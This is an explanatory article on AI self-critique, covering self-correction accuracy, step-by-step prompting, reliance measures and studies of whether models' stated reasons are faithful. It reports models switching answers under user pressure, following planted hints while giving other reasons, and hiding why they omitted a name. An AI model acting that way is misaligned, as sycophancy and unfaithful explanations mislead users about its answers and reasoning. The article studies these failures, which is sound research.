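# Asking AI models to critique their own answers: effects on accuracy and on users' reliance

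## What it means to ask a model to critique itself, and how the effects are measured

Self-critique, in AI, means a language model's written assessment of the faults in its own answer. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write fluently whether or not what they write is true, so many guides to chatbots recommend asking a second question after the first answer. The user might ask for the model's reasons, the case against its answer, or which parts it is unsure about, or might just ask "are you sure?"

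By March 2026 the journalist Eric Hal Schwartz had suggested, in TechRadar's *This simple ChatGPT trick forces the AI to poke holes*, that readers reply to ChatGPT with the words "convince me otherwise". In September, in TechRadar's *Ask ChatGPT ‘What are you unsure about?’*, Schwartz recommended the question "What are you unsure about in your answer?" Abertay University's *ai for study skills* similarly suggests that students ask an AI tool to explain its reasoning or critique its own answer, and the consultancy BCG has told executives that asking a model whether it has erred will often expose its false statements. These recommendations are not evidence that the technique works.

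To judge whether self-critique works, we can measure whether a model's answers are more accurate after it has criticised them. We can also measure whether the exchange helps or harms the user's own reasoning, and whether the user ends up trusting the AI about as much as it deserves.

### What a model does with a follow-up message

A language model answers a follow-up by writing new text that continues the whole conversation, including its own first answer. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their software to Claude, the company's model, shows how this works. The standard interface does not store the conversation between requests, so the programmer's software sends all of it every time. (A newer option keeps it on Anthropic's side for a few minutes.) Programmers can also write messages themselves and include them in the conversation as Claude's.

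When a model criticises its first answer, it reads that answer as part of the transcript, along with the original question and the user's latest message, and writes a comment on it. If the user then asks for the reasons behind the answer, the explanation is also new text, and it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

Suppose a user asks what a coat costs if the shop raises the £80 price by 25% and later takes 25% off. The model answers £80, saying that the two changes cancel out. The user asks it to look for mistakes. The model writes that the discount applies to the raised price of £100 and so takes off £25, while the increase added only £20. The user then asks for a corrected answer, and the model correctly gives £75. Critique and revision are separate steps here, and many users will stop after the critique.

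Software can also run the steps without a person in between. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a common chain in which Claude drafts an answer, reviews it against set criteria and then refines it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes a prompt for the last step of such a chain. The prompt contains the question, the previous attempt and the critique, and instructs the model to fix any errors the critique found and otherwise keep the original logic. It also forbids the model to apologise or mention that it is correcting a mistake, so someone who received only that output could not tell that there had been an earlier answer.

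### Reasons, critiques, counterarguments and bare challenges

Advice about chatbots tends to treat these four requests as one technique. They ask for different things.

When users ask a model for its reasons, they are asking it to support what it has already written. To justify the wrong price of £80, it might say that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out. This reply is of some use, because a careful reader could catch the mistake. But the user hasn't asked the model to look for faults, so it may never do so.

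A request for a critique directs the model to look for faults but allows that there may be none. If the first answer was £75, the best critique is a short statement that the sum is correct. Schwartz's question about what ChatGPT is unsure of is a request of this kind, because it asks for the weak points of an answer without assuming that the conclusion is false.

The prompt "Convince me otherwise" asks for a counterargument whether or not the original answer is right. It can produce a case against £75 as readily as one against £80, so getting a counterargument is little evidence of which price is right. TechRadar concedes that ChatGPT can swing too far in the opposite direction. Its examples are whether to pay for a productivity app and whether to change careers. The prompt suits these questions better than it suits a calculation, because they have real considerations on both sides and a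 single answer is likely to leave some out.

A challenge is any follow-up message that questions an answer, with or without an argument against it. "Are you sure?" is a bare challenge, meaning one without an argument. It can be a neutral request to check again or a polite way of telling someone that they are wrong, and the words alone do not show which. A demonstration in TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) shows how quickly the first can turn into the second. The presenter, Mikah Sargent, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 for the capital of Australia and got the right answer, Canberra. He replied "Are you sure?", then claimed that it was Sydney, and finally expressed frustration and told the model to admit that he was right. The later messages added a false claim and social pressure, but no argument. If a model changes its answer after messages like these, the likely cause is sycophancy,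 its tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, rather than the discovery of an error.

### Revising with and without outside information

Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without new information from outside. In Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), the large language model (LLM) receives the original question, its previous answer and an instruction to reconsider. It gets no search results, output from other software or hints from an answer key.

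Revision with external feedback is a different procedure. The model might see the result of running its code, a page from a web search, or a correction from a person, any of which can contain information that the first attempt lacked. This matters because the hard part for a model is detecting that it has made an error, according to Ryo Kamoi, a Penn State researcher who surveyed the field with colleagues. Kamoi's team found that outside tools typically helped models fix their mistakes, according to *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM.

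Everyday advice blurs the line between self-critique and external feedback. In the September TechRadar article, Schwartz explains that ChatGPT would often point to an unstated assumption in its answer, and that he could then supply the missing information. If the next answer was better, that was partly because of the facts he added. Prompting the user for this external feedback may be the most useful thing Schwartz's question does, but the improvement shows little about whether a model can repair an answer alone. More subtly, a user who asks "are you sure?" only when an answer looks wrong is also giving the model a hint, which a user who asks it after every answer is not.

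A user's follow-up may be the first check an answer gets, or the model may have already checked it more than once. Many current systems are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out long working before they answer, often with checks along the way. In its prompting guide, Anthropic also recommends asking Claude to verify its answer before finishing, and states that this catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which checks its own work well without the instruction. For that model, the extra request can cause excessive checking that takes time and adds length.

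### Counting what a revision does

If a question has a known right answer, a revision can have only four outcomes.

| First answer | Revised answer | Outcome | With the coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct answer preserved | £75, then £75 |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful flip | £75, then £80 |
| Wrong | Right | Recovery | £80, then £75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Persistent error | £80, then £80 or £70 |

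Only recoveries and harmful flips change a model's score, so the change in accuracy is the number of recoveries minus the number of harmful flips, divided by the number of questions. This figure doesn't show how many of each occurred. A model that gains two points on a hundred questions may have corrected two wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or it may have corrected twelve and spoiled ten. Most people would be more hesitant to ask the second model to reconsider an important answer.

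For this reason Zhang reports two rates alongside accuracy. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision turns right. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it turns wrong. They have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not give the change in accuracy. The correct relation is:

change in accuracy = (share initially wrong × recovery rate) − (share initially right × harm rate)

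The formula implies that, if the recovery and harm rates stay fixed, a second attempt helps less as a model's initial accuracy rises, and eventually makes its answers worse overall. Suppose a model has a recovery rate of 40% and a harm rate of 5%. If it first gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, the second attempt corrects 200 answers and spoils 25, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. If it first gets 900 right, the second attempt corrects 40 and spoils 45, a loss of 0.5 points. The break-even point is an initial accuracy equal to the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is about 89% here.

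This accounting has two limits in ordinary use. First, it needs an answer key. According to Communications of the ACM, research on self-correction has concentrated on problems with well-defined answers because mistakes are hard to define in open-ended conversation. Nobody can compute a harm rate for advice on changing careers, yet that is the sort of question for which the press recommends asking for a counterargument. Second, the accounting assumes that the revised answer replaces the first one. This is usually true in an automatic chain, but a person using a chatbot sees both answers and can keep the first, so a harmful flip does damage only if the person accepts it.

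### Reliance, calibration and dependence

Users' reliance on an answer needs its own measures. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind. Someone in a hurry, for example, may follow an answer without trusting it much. Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

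To measure reliance, many experimenters ask a participant for an answer, show the AI's answer, and then ask again. They count how often people switch to the AI's answer or, with numerical estimates, measure how far their estimates move toward it. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Without the initial guess, experimenters couldn't distinguish a participant who agreed with the AI all along from one who changed their answer to match it. Even this design does not suit chats well. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the case of a user who accepts a model's argument but does not follow its recommendation, and ask whether that user relied on the model.

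Any fair measure has to count both overreliance, which is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance, which is rejecting right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user accepts every answer. The user then starts reading a critique of each answer, grows more doubtful, and rejects 15 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. Overreliance falls from 20 cases to five, but underreliance rises from none to 15, so the user handles 80 answers appropriately both times. The user's doubt is selective, since they now reject three-quarters of the wrong answers and under a fifth of the right ones. But the chatbot gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so the user still rejects as many right answers as wrong ones.

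Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A person who is 80% confident in each of a set of answers is well calibrated if 80% of them are right, and overconfident if only 60% are. The same applies to a model that attaches a percentage to its answers. Confidence can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational style made users more likely to trust a chatbot even when its information was badly wrong.

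Dependence is a lasting loss of skill, persistence or willingness to think without the AI. A shopper who asks a chatbot about the coat, accepts £80 and pays £5 too much has overrelied on a single answer, but may do the next sum unaided. Another shopper has asked a chatbot about every discount for two years, has always received the right price, and can no longer work one out without it. This shopper is dependent despite never having accepted a wrong answer. Overreliance and dependence can reinforce each other, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, but either can arise alone. A half-hour experiment can measure overreliance but will reveal very little about dependence.

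### Why the two questions can have different answers

A critique can improve the text while making the reader less critical. The user who watches the model correct £80 to £75 may conclude that an answer is safe once the model has checked it, and may then accept a harmful flip in the next revision. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona and colleagues tested six models that assessed and rewrote their own output over several rounds. Communications of the ACM reports that the wording often became easier to understand, but the answer itself was often no better. Since users can mistake polish for reliability, such revisions could increase overreliance without improving accuracy.

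A model may also produce a counterargument, keep its original answer word for word, and still help the reader. TechRadar argues that the prompt "convince me otherwise" is useful because disagreement encourages people to slow down and compare. On that view, even a partly mistaken critique could help a reader who checks it, but a reader who doesn't may abandon a right answer because the objection sounded good. An experiment that scores only the model's revised answers would record no change in either case.

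## Asking for reasons: step-by-step prompts and accuracy

Asking for reasons is the mildest follow-up because it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. Its effect on accuracy depends first on when the model writes the reasons.

### Reasons before the answer and after it

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If a user asks about the coat and tells the model to work through the sum first, the model may write that the raised price is £100 and that 25% of £100 is £25. The right answer, £75, is then easy to reach. If the reply instead begins with "£80", the model writes its reasons after the answer. It may defend £80, or it may notice the mistake and revise the answer, but reasons written afterwards can't have improved the first answer.

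*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a word problem about the water in a mixture of two fruit drinks as an example. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, began its reply with the wrong answer, 16 litres. Its explanation soon reached the correct total of 15 litres, but the model kept calculating and ended by reaffirming 16. Mathstral, a small model that Mistral tuned for mathematics, worked through the same problem in order and got 15.

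Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model gives its reasons before its answer, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They placed eight questions with worked solutions before the question they wanted answered, and the model imitated the working. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Small models wrote fluent but illogical working and did not benefit. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the worked examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", the form most advice now uses.

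Wei and colleagues also tested worked examples that gave the answer before the reasoning, and the models scored about the same as with no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did not help either, so the gain did not come merely from writing more before answering.

Asking a model to justify its answer afterwards can still affect the answer if the model receives the request before answering. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. This raised accuracy in about 85% of 117 model-test pairings, compared with simply asking for the answer. The models had written no reasons when they answered, so the instruction itself must have made the difference. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model computes some of what it will need for later text while it writes the earlier text.

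Most of these gains were small. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 38.2% to 43.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only one point on GSM8K. GPT-5.4 Mini gained less than a point on each. The average relative improvement was 15.57%, but some models' very low starting scores inflated that figure. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, doubled its score on one mathematics competition by going from 1.4% to 2.9%. A user who asks "why?" in a second message gets none of this benefit, because the model has already answered.

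Putting the reasons first is not always better, either. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, writing out the working first made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested models that had to support their answers with evidence from a document. The order made a significant difference to GPT-4 on three of five sets of questions, mostly in favour of answering first, but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5. These results fit the explanation above, since written working helps when a later step needs the result of an earlier one, as in the coat sum, and helps less when the task is to find the right passage.

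### Testing the prompt again on newer models

In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School retested the step-by-step prompt in a report subtitled *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) summarise its design and main claim in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. The Wharton team used one wording of the prompt, ran each question 25 times, and compared the results with those from asking for the answer alone and from giving the bare question. The prompt helped models that do not reason by default, especially older or smaller ones, but its benefit to dedicated reasoning models was negligible.

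A larger experiment from July 2026 reached much the same conclusion. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight ways of prompting on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, about 4,300 questions in total, in subjects that included medicine, physics and mathematics. They tested all eight prompts on eight models that they did not otherwise ask to reason, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B. They also tested them on four open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download and run), two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.

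In the first group, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7%, a gain of 4.4 points. Accuracy was higher than with the direct prompt in 59 of the 80 pairings of a model with a question set, and lower in 18. More elaborate prompts, such as one telling the model to devise a plan first, did about as well, with gains between 3.9 and 4.7 points and no statistically significant differences. In the reasoning group, average accuracy was 70.8% with the direct prompt and 70.7% with the step-by-step one. Judging by the reported test, this result is compatible with a true effect of about one point in either direction, but not with one near the first group's gain.

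Preet and colleagues ran each question once, so they can't show how much a model's answers vary between attempts. The Wharton team ran each question 25 times. Preet and colleagues also gave the commercial reasoning models only the direct prompt, so the finding of no measurable gain comes from four open-weight models.

Switching on built-in reasoning raised accuracy much more than the step-by-step prompt did for at least one model. GPT-5.4 rose from 61.2% to 73.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 68.1% to 70.2%. Users wait and pay for the extra text. With a medium allowance for reasoning, GPT-5.4 averaged 590 reasoning tokens per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1,611. With a low allowance, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 406 tokens per question and scored exactly the same as it had without reasoning.

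### Why reasoning models gain so little

A reasoning model works step by step even without the prompt. Pushkin and colleagues found the same pattern in small models from 2024 that predate most of today's reasoning models. They gave three of them the GSM8K problems, first with no instructions and then with "Let's think step by step". Mathstral and Qwen2.5 7B, which tended to show their working unprompted, gained 2.3 points each. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that began with 16 litres, gained 14.1 points.

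The original 2022 method, which puts worked examples before the question, could lower accuracy. Mathstral scored 83.8% without examples and at most 74.2% with examples from the GSM8K collection. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the drop to distraction, because the model has to imitate the examples' style and format as well as solve the problem.

If a step-by-step prompt improves accuracy only slightly, the reason may be that the models were already reasoning without being asked, rather than that reasoning doesn't help them. To measure how often this happens, Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer to GSM8K problems and not to show working under any circumstances. The models still wrote more than 16 tokens a third of the time, though some of these replies only restated the question. When the request did not mention working, nearly every reply was longer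 than 16 tokens.

To get direct answers, the researchers had to write the opening of each answer for the model and stop it after at most 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model they ran with its reasoning mode switched off, the measured benefit of the step-by-step prompt depended heavily on the comparison. On 398 competition mathematics questions, accuracy with that prompt was 2.7 points higher than when the model was simply asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than when the answer was forced. When asked for the answer alone, the model had still written a long reply to 79% of the questions.

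The 16-point figure better reflects how much this model benefits from writing out its working, while the 2.7-point figure is closer to what a user would gain by asking it to. Even the 4.4 points in ReasonLab may be too high for everyday use, because the direct prompt there asked for only the letter of the answer, which few chatbot users do. Ariel and colleagues add that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let anyone switch reasoning off. For users of those models, the 2022 technique of adding "think step by step" is largely outdated.

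### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

People also ask for reasons to judge an answer, so it matters whether the reasons are faithful, meaning that they are the ones that actually produced the answer. Experimenters can't directly observe how a model reached an answer, so they often introduce an influence whose effect they can detect, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. Young kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option (10,276 for the five kinds of hint that used words) and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

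| What the hint told the model | Switches to the hinted answer | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

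Models acknowledged the hint in their working in 69.7% of cases on average, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often. The two hints that models acknowledged least often, a previous answer and an expert's opinion, are also the most likely to appear in an ordinary chat.

The exact rates are uncertain. Classifying the same responses by a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Chen and colleagues, whose six kinds of hint Young used, had earlier found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model. Some answers may also have changed through ordinary variation between two runs, in which case there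 was no influence to acknowledge. But in both experiments, many answers changed to match a hint while the model's working gave other reasons.

The models acknowledged the hint far less often in the final answer, the part that most users read, than in the working. A cruder keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the workings and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt may explain part of this gap, because it told the models to select one option and did not ask them to explain their choice.

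Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models to explain their answers. They requested lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which three reasoning models named Einstein almost every time. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave Einstein out, for either a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or an extreme one (he was human, and the model hated humans). Across 50 such lists, the share of replies containing the expected name fell from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

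When Hao and colleagues asked why the name was missing, the models mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the mild reason 35.3% of the time and the extreme one 5.1% of the time. The rates were 70.9% and 17.9% for Qwen3-235B, and 14.2% and 1.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. These figures seem to count every reply, including those that had kept the name, so they probably understate how often the models disclosed the reason after leaving the name out, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The set-up is also artificial, since real users don't plant sentences in a model's reasoning, but it is the closest of these experiments to a user asking "why?" after reading an answer.

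Models also give unfaithful reasons when nothing has been planted to influence their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this on standard test questions, though less often in reasoning models. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its argument to suit each.

Measurements of a model's internal activity help to explain how this can happen. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could predict the final answer from that activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes wrote false premises to support that answer, or reasons from which the answer did not follow. The difficulty of the question seems to matter. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that on easy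 recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B often became strongly confident early but kept writing. On hard science questions, where written reasoning is more needed, it looked more like a real search for the answer and so was more informative.

### Judging an answer by its reasons

These results limit what a user can learn by asking "why?". Suppose someone asks about the coat and mentions that the shop assistant said £80. The model may repeat £80 because of that remark, then justify it with a claim about percentages. The user now seems to have two independent opinions in favour of £80 but has only the shop assistant's. The explanation would not reveal this, and explanations can make readers trust wrong answers more, as well as right ones.

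A user can check an argument on its merits, whatever produced it. Whether 25% of £100 is £25, for example, does not depend on how the model came to write it. A 2022 study by Wei and colleagues offers some support for this. They read the working that Google's LaMDA model had written for 100 GSM8K problems, 50 of which it had answered correctly and 50 incorrectly. The reasoning was sound for 48 of the right answers. Of the wrong answers, 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence in their working, which an attentive reader has a fair chance of noticing. The working for the other 46% was almost correct apart from a small slip, such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and a reader has to redo the sum to catch those.

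The reply is strongest when the reader can verify every step and the steps determine the answer. Many everyday questions don't meet both conditions. A user who asks why Einstein is missing from the list can judge whether diversity of fields is a good criterion, but can't tell from the explanation that he was left out for some other reason. A chatbot can also give accurate reasons for choosing one productivity app while leaving out a better one, and checking those reasons won't reveal the missing app.

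## The first tests of self-correction, 2023 and 2024

The first experiments on self-correction used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Their developers have since replaced these models several times, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. The experiments still matter because they exposed several ways a test can make self-correction look better than it is, and a careless test of a new model can repeat all of them.

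The common belief early on was that models could correct their mistakes by themselves, Liangming Pan told Communications of the ACM.

### The Self-Refine loop

Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, describes a procedure for self-correction. A model writes an answer, gives feedback on it in response to a second prompt, and uses that feedback to revise the answer in response to a third. It then repeats the feedback and revision steps on the new version.

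The feedback could be quite specific. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reprint the prompt for conversation, which showed the model sample replies rated out of three on each of ten qualities. One reply, to someone who wanted to talk about Taylor Swift, was "Sure, Taylor Swift sounds like a good topic." It scored 17 out of 30, with full marks for safety and fluency but only one out of three for being interesting.

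Self-Refine helped most with writing tasks, such as making a reply more engaging, reversing the sentiment of a review, or working 20 to 30 given concepts into a passage. The share of given concepts that appeared in the passages rose from 44% to 67%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the improvement in mathematics was negligible. They suggest that a model can often judge whether a reply suits its purpose but struggles to spot an error in its own reasoning.

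Other researchers did report gains on reasoning. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer" and then use them to improve the answer. Its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from the previous section, rose from 78.0% to 85.4%. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, tested a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. They reported a 14% improvement when the model already had the relevant text.

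### Accuracy before and after

Huang's team, mostly at Google DeepMind, repeated these experiments with the same kinds of prompt but let the models decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. They used GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five answer choices per question. The models had to answer HotpotQA from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. To save money, the other models answered a random 200 from each of those two sets. The HotpotQA set had 100 questions.

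Each round consisted of a critique and a new answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
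| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

After two rounds, accuracy was lower in every row. Some of the drops mean little, such as GPT-4-Turbo's one-point loss on CommonSenseQA, which amounts to two questions out of 200. GPT-3.5's drop on the same test is much harder to attribute to chance, since the model answered the full set and its score halved.

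The wording of the prompt probably contributed. An instruction to find problems implies that there are some, and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question, so a model reconsidering its answer may switch to one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and the results varied. When the prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by only half a point. With the same prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell after one round by four points on GSM8K and by 40 points on CommonSenseQA. None of the three prompts raised either model's accuracy on either test.

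On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Even a change to the right answer could follow a faulty critique. In one problem, a host invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18. In its critique, it rejected the figure of 0.75, which the problem had supplied, but then recalculated and reached the right answer, $24.

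Huang and colleagues suggest that a request for critique adds no information about the problem but gives the model something else to respond to. If the first prompt was good, the extra text can lead the model to a worse answer.

### How an answer key creates a gain from nothing

Kim and colleagues let GPT-3.5 revise each answer at most twice, and their program stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so GPT-3.5 never revised a correct first answer. They disclosed this, and added that without the key their method equalled ordinary prompting on half of the tests and did worse on the rest. For HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues likewise checked each answer against the key between attempts and retried only the questions answered incorrectly.

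Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets six right, and an experimenter then "revises" its answers by tossing a coin. If she checks the answer key first and tosses only for the four wrong answers, on average two of them become right, and the score rises from six to eight. Without the key, she must toss for all ten. On average, three of the six right answers become wrong and two of the four wrong ones become right, so the score falls to five.

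The coin is no more likely to be right on the second flip than on the first. In the formula from the first section, the answer key sets the harm rate to zero, so any recoveries produce a gain.

An early version of the paper by Huang and colleagues applies the same reasoning to CommonSenseQA. With the answer key used to decide when to stop, two rounds of self-critique raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing at random among the options not yet tried would have raised it to 87.9%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, but guessing would have raised it to 91.0%. Four rounds of guessing would reach 100%, because each question has only five options.

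Stopping at a right answer is legitimate if something available in real use can recognise one, as when programmers run code against tests. Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, and it solved 60% on its first attempt. It solved 52% when it reflected on its code and revised it without running tests, and 68% when it also wrote tests and saw their results. With test results but no written reflection, it solved 60%, so reflection seems to have helped once there was a test result to reflect on. However, each of these differences amounts to only four problems.

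### Weak first prompts

Self-correction also appears to help when the first prompt is poorly written. In the Self-Refine task with 20 to 30 concepts, the first prompt did not clearly state that the passage had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran this task with GPT-3.5, Self-Refine raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added an instruction to the first prompt to include all the concepts. With that change, the first draft covered 81.8% of them, and three rounds of Self-Refine lowered coverage to 75.1%.

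Kamoi and colleagues found that, in the conversation task, the instructions for the first reply described the desired response as "not interesting" and "not very engaging", and the feedback prompt then penalized replies for those faults. Some of the improvement came from removing a bad instruction. Many studies of making text less offensive have a milder form of this problem, because they did not ask for inoffensive text until the revision.

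The revisions may still be useful to the people who receive them. But a user who knows what an answer must contain will usually get a better answer by saying so in the first message than by leaving it for a critique.

### The same number of calls, spent on a vote

Huang and colleagues' other objection is to the number of calls self-critique makes to the model. One round takes three calls, for the answer, the critique and the revision, and two rounds take five. The same calls could produce several independent answers, from which a program picks the most common, a method called self-consistency. If three independent attempts at the coat problem give £75, £80 and £75, the program picks £75.

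Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, a method related to self-critique in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 and the full GSM8K set, on which a single answer per question scored 76.7%.

| Answers generated | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
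| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate is more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a vote over the same number of answers, and its deficit against the vote widens from about two points to five. This is likely because the copies of the model stop being independent once they have read each other's work, so an error can spread from one to the rest.

Huang and colleagues did not run this comparison for a single model criticising itself, but their figures allow a rough one. A vote over three answers gained almost six points, while one round of self-critique, which also takes three calls, lost 0.8. The two results come from different versions of GPT-3.5, however. Voting also works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy with prices but not with advice about changing careers.

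### Finding an error and fixing one

A model that fails to correct itself may have missed the error, or found it but been unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*.

Researchers collected 2,186 worked solutions that PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that change places, and closing brackets in the right order. For four of the five, at least three people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles. A solution could contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. For example, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" from a half-sorted list but included it in its correct final answer.

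Five models then had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9%. GPT-3.5 never got above 15% overall with any of the three ways of asking, and PaLM 2, which was checking its own work, never got above 25%. When the models examined each step separately, they became considerably worse at recognising solutions with no mistakes.

Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could correct an error once its location was known. Their program cut off the model's solution just before the first wrong step, had the model write that step again until it came out differently or eight tries had failed, and let it continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, and made between 0% and 11% of the right answers wrong. When the program restarted from a random step, it corrected fewer answers on every puzzle and usually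 made more right answers wrong.

Tyen and colleagues conclude that models can correct errors when given their location. This slightly overstates the result, because PaLM 2 was given neither a critique nor an explanation of what was wrong. It only got another try at the point where the error occurred, which is less help than a user gives by pointing out a mistake.

Even this method can lower accuracy when the first answers are already good, as the first section's formula implies. On the puzzle about moving objects, it corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. At those rates, a model that began at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that began at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 92.8% figure is uncertain because the 6.7% rate comes from three spoiled answers out of 45.

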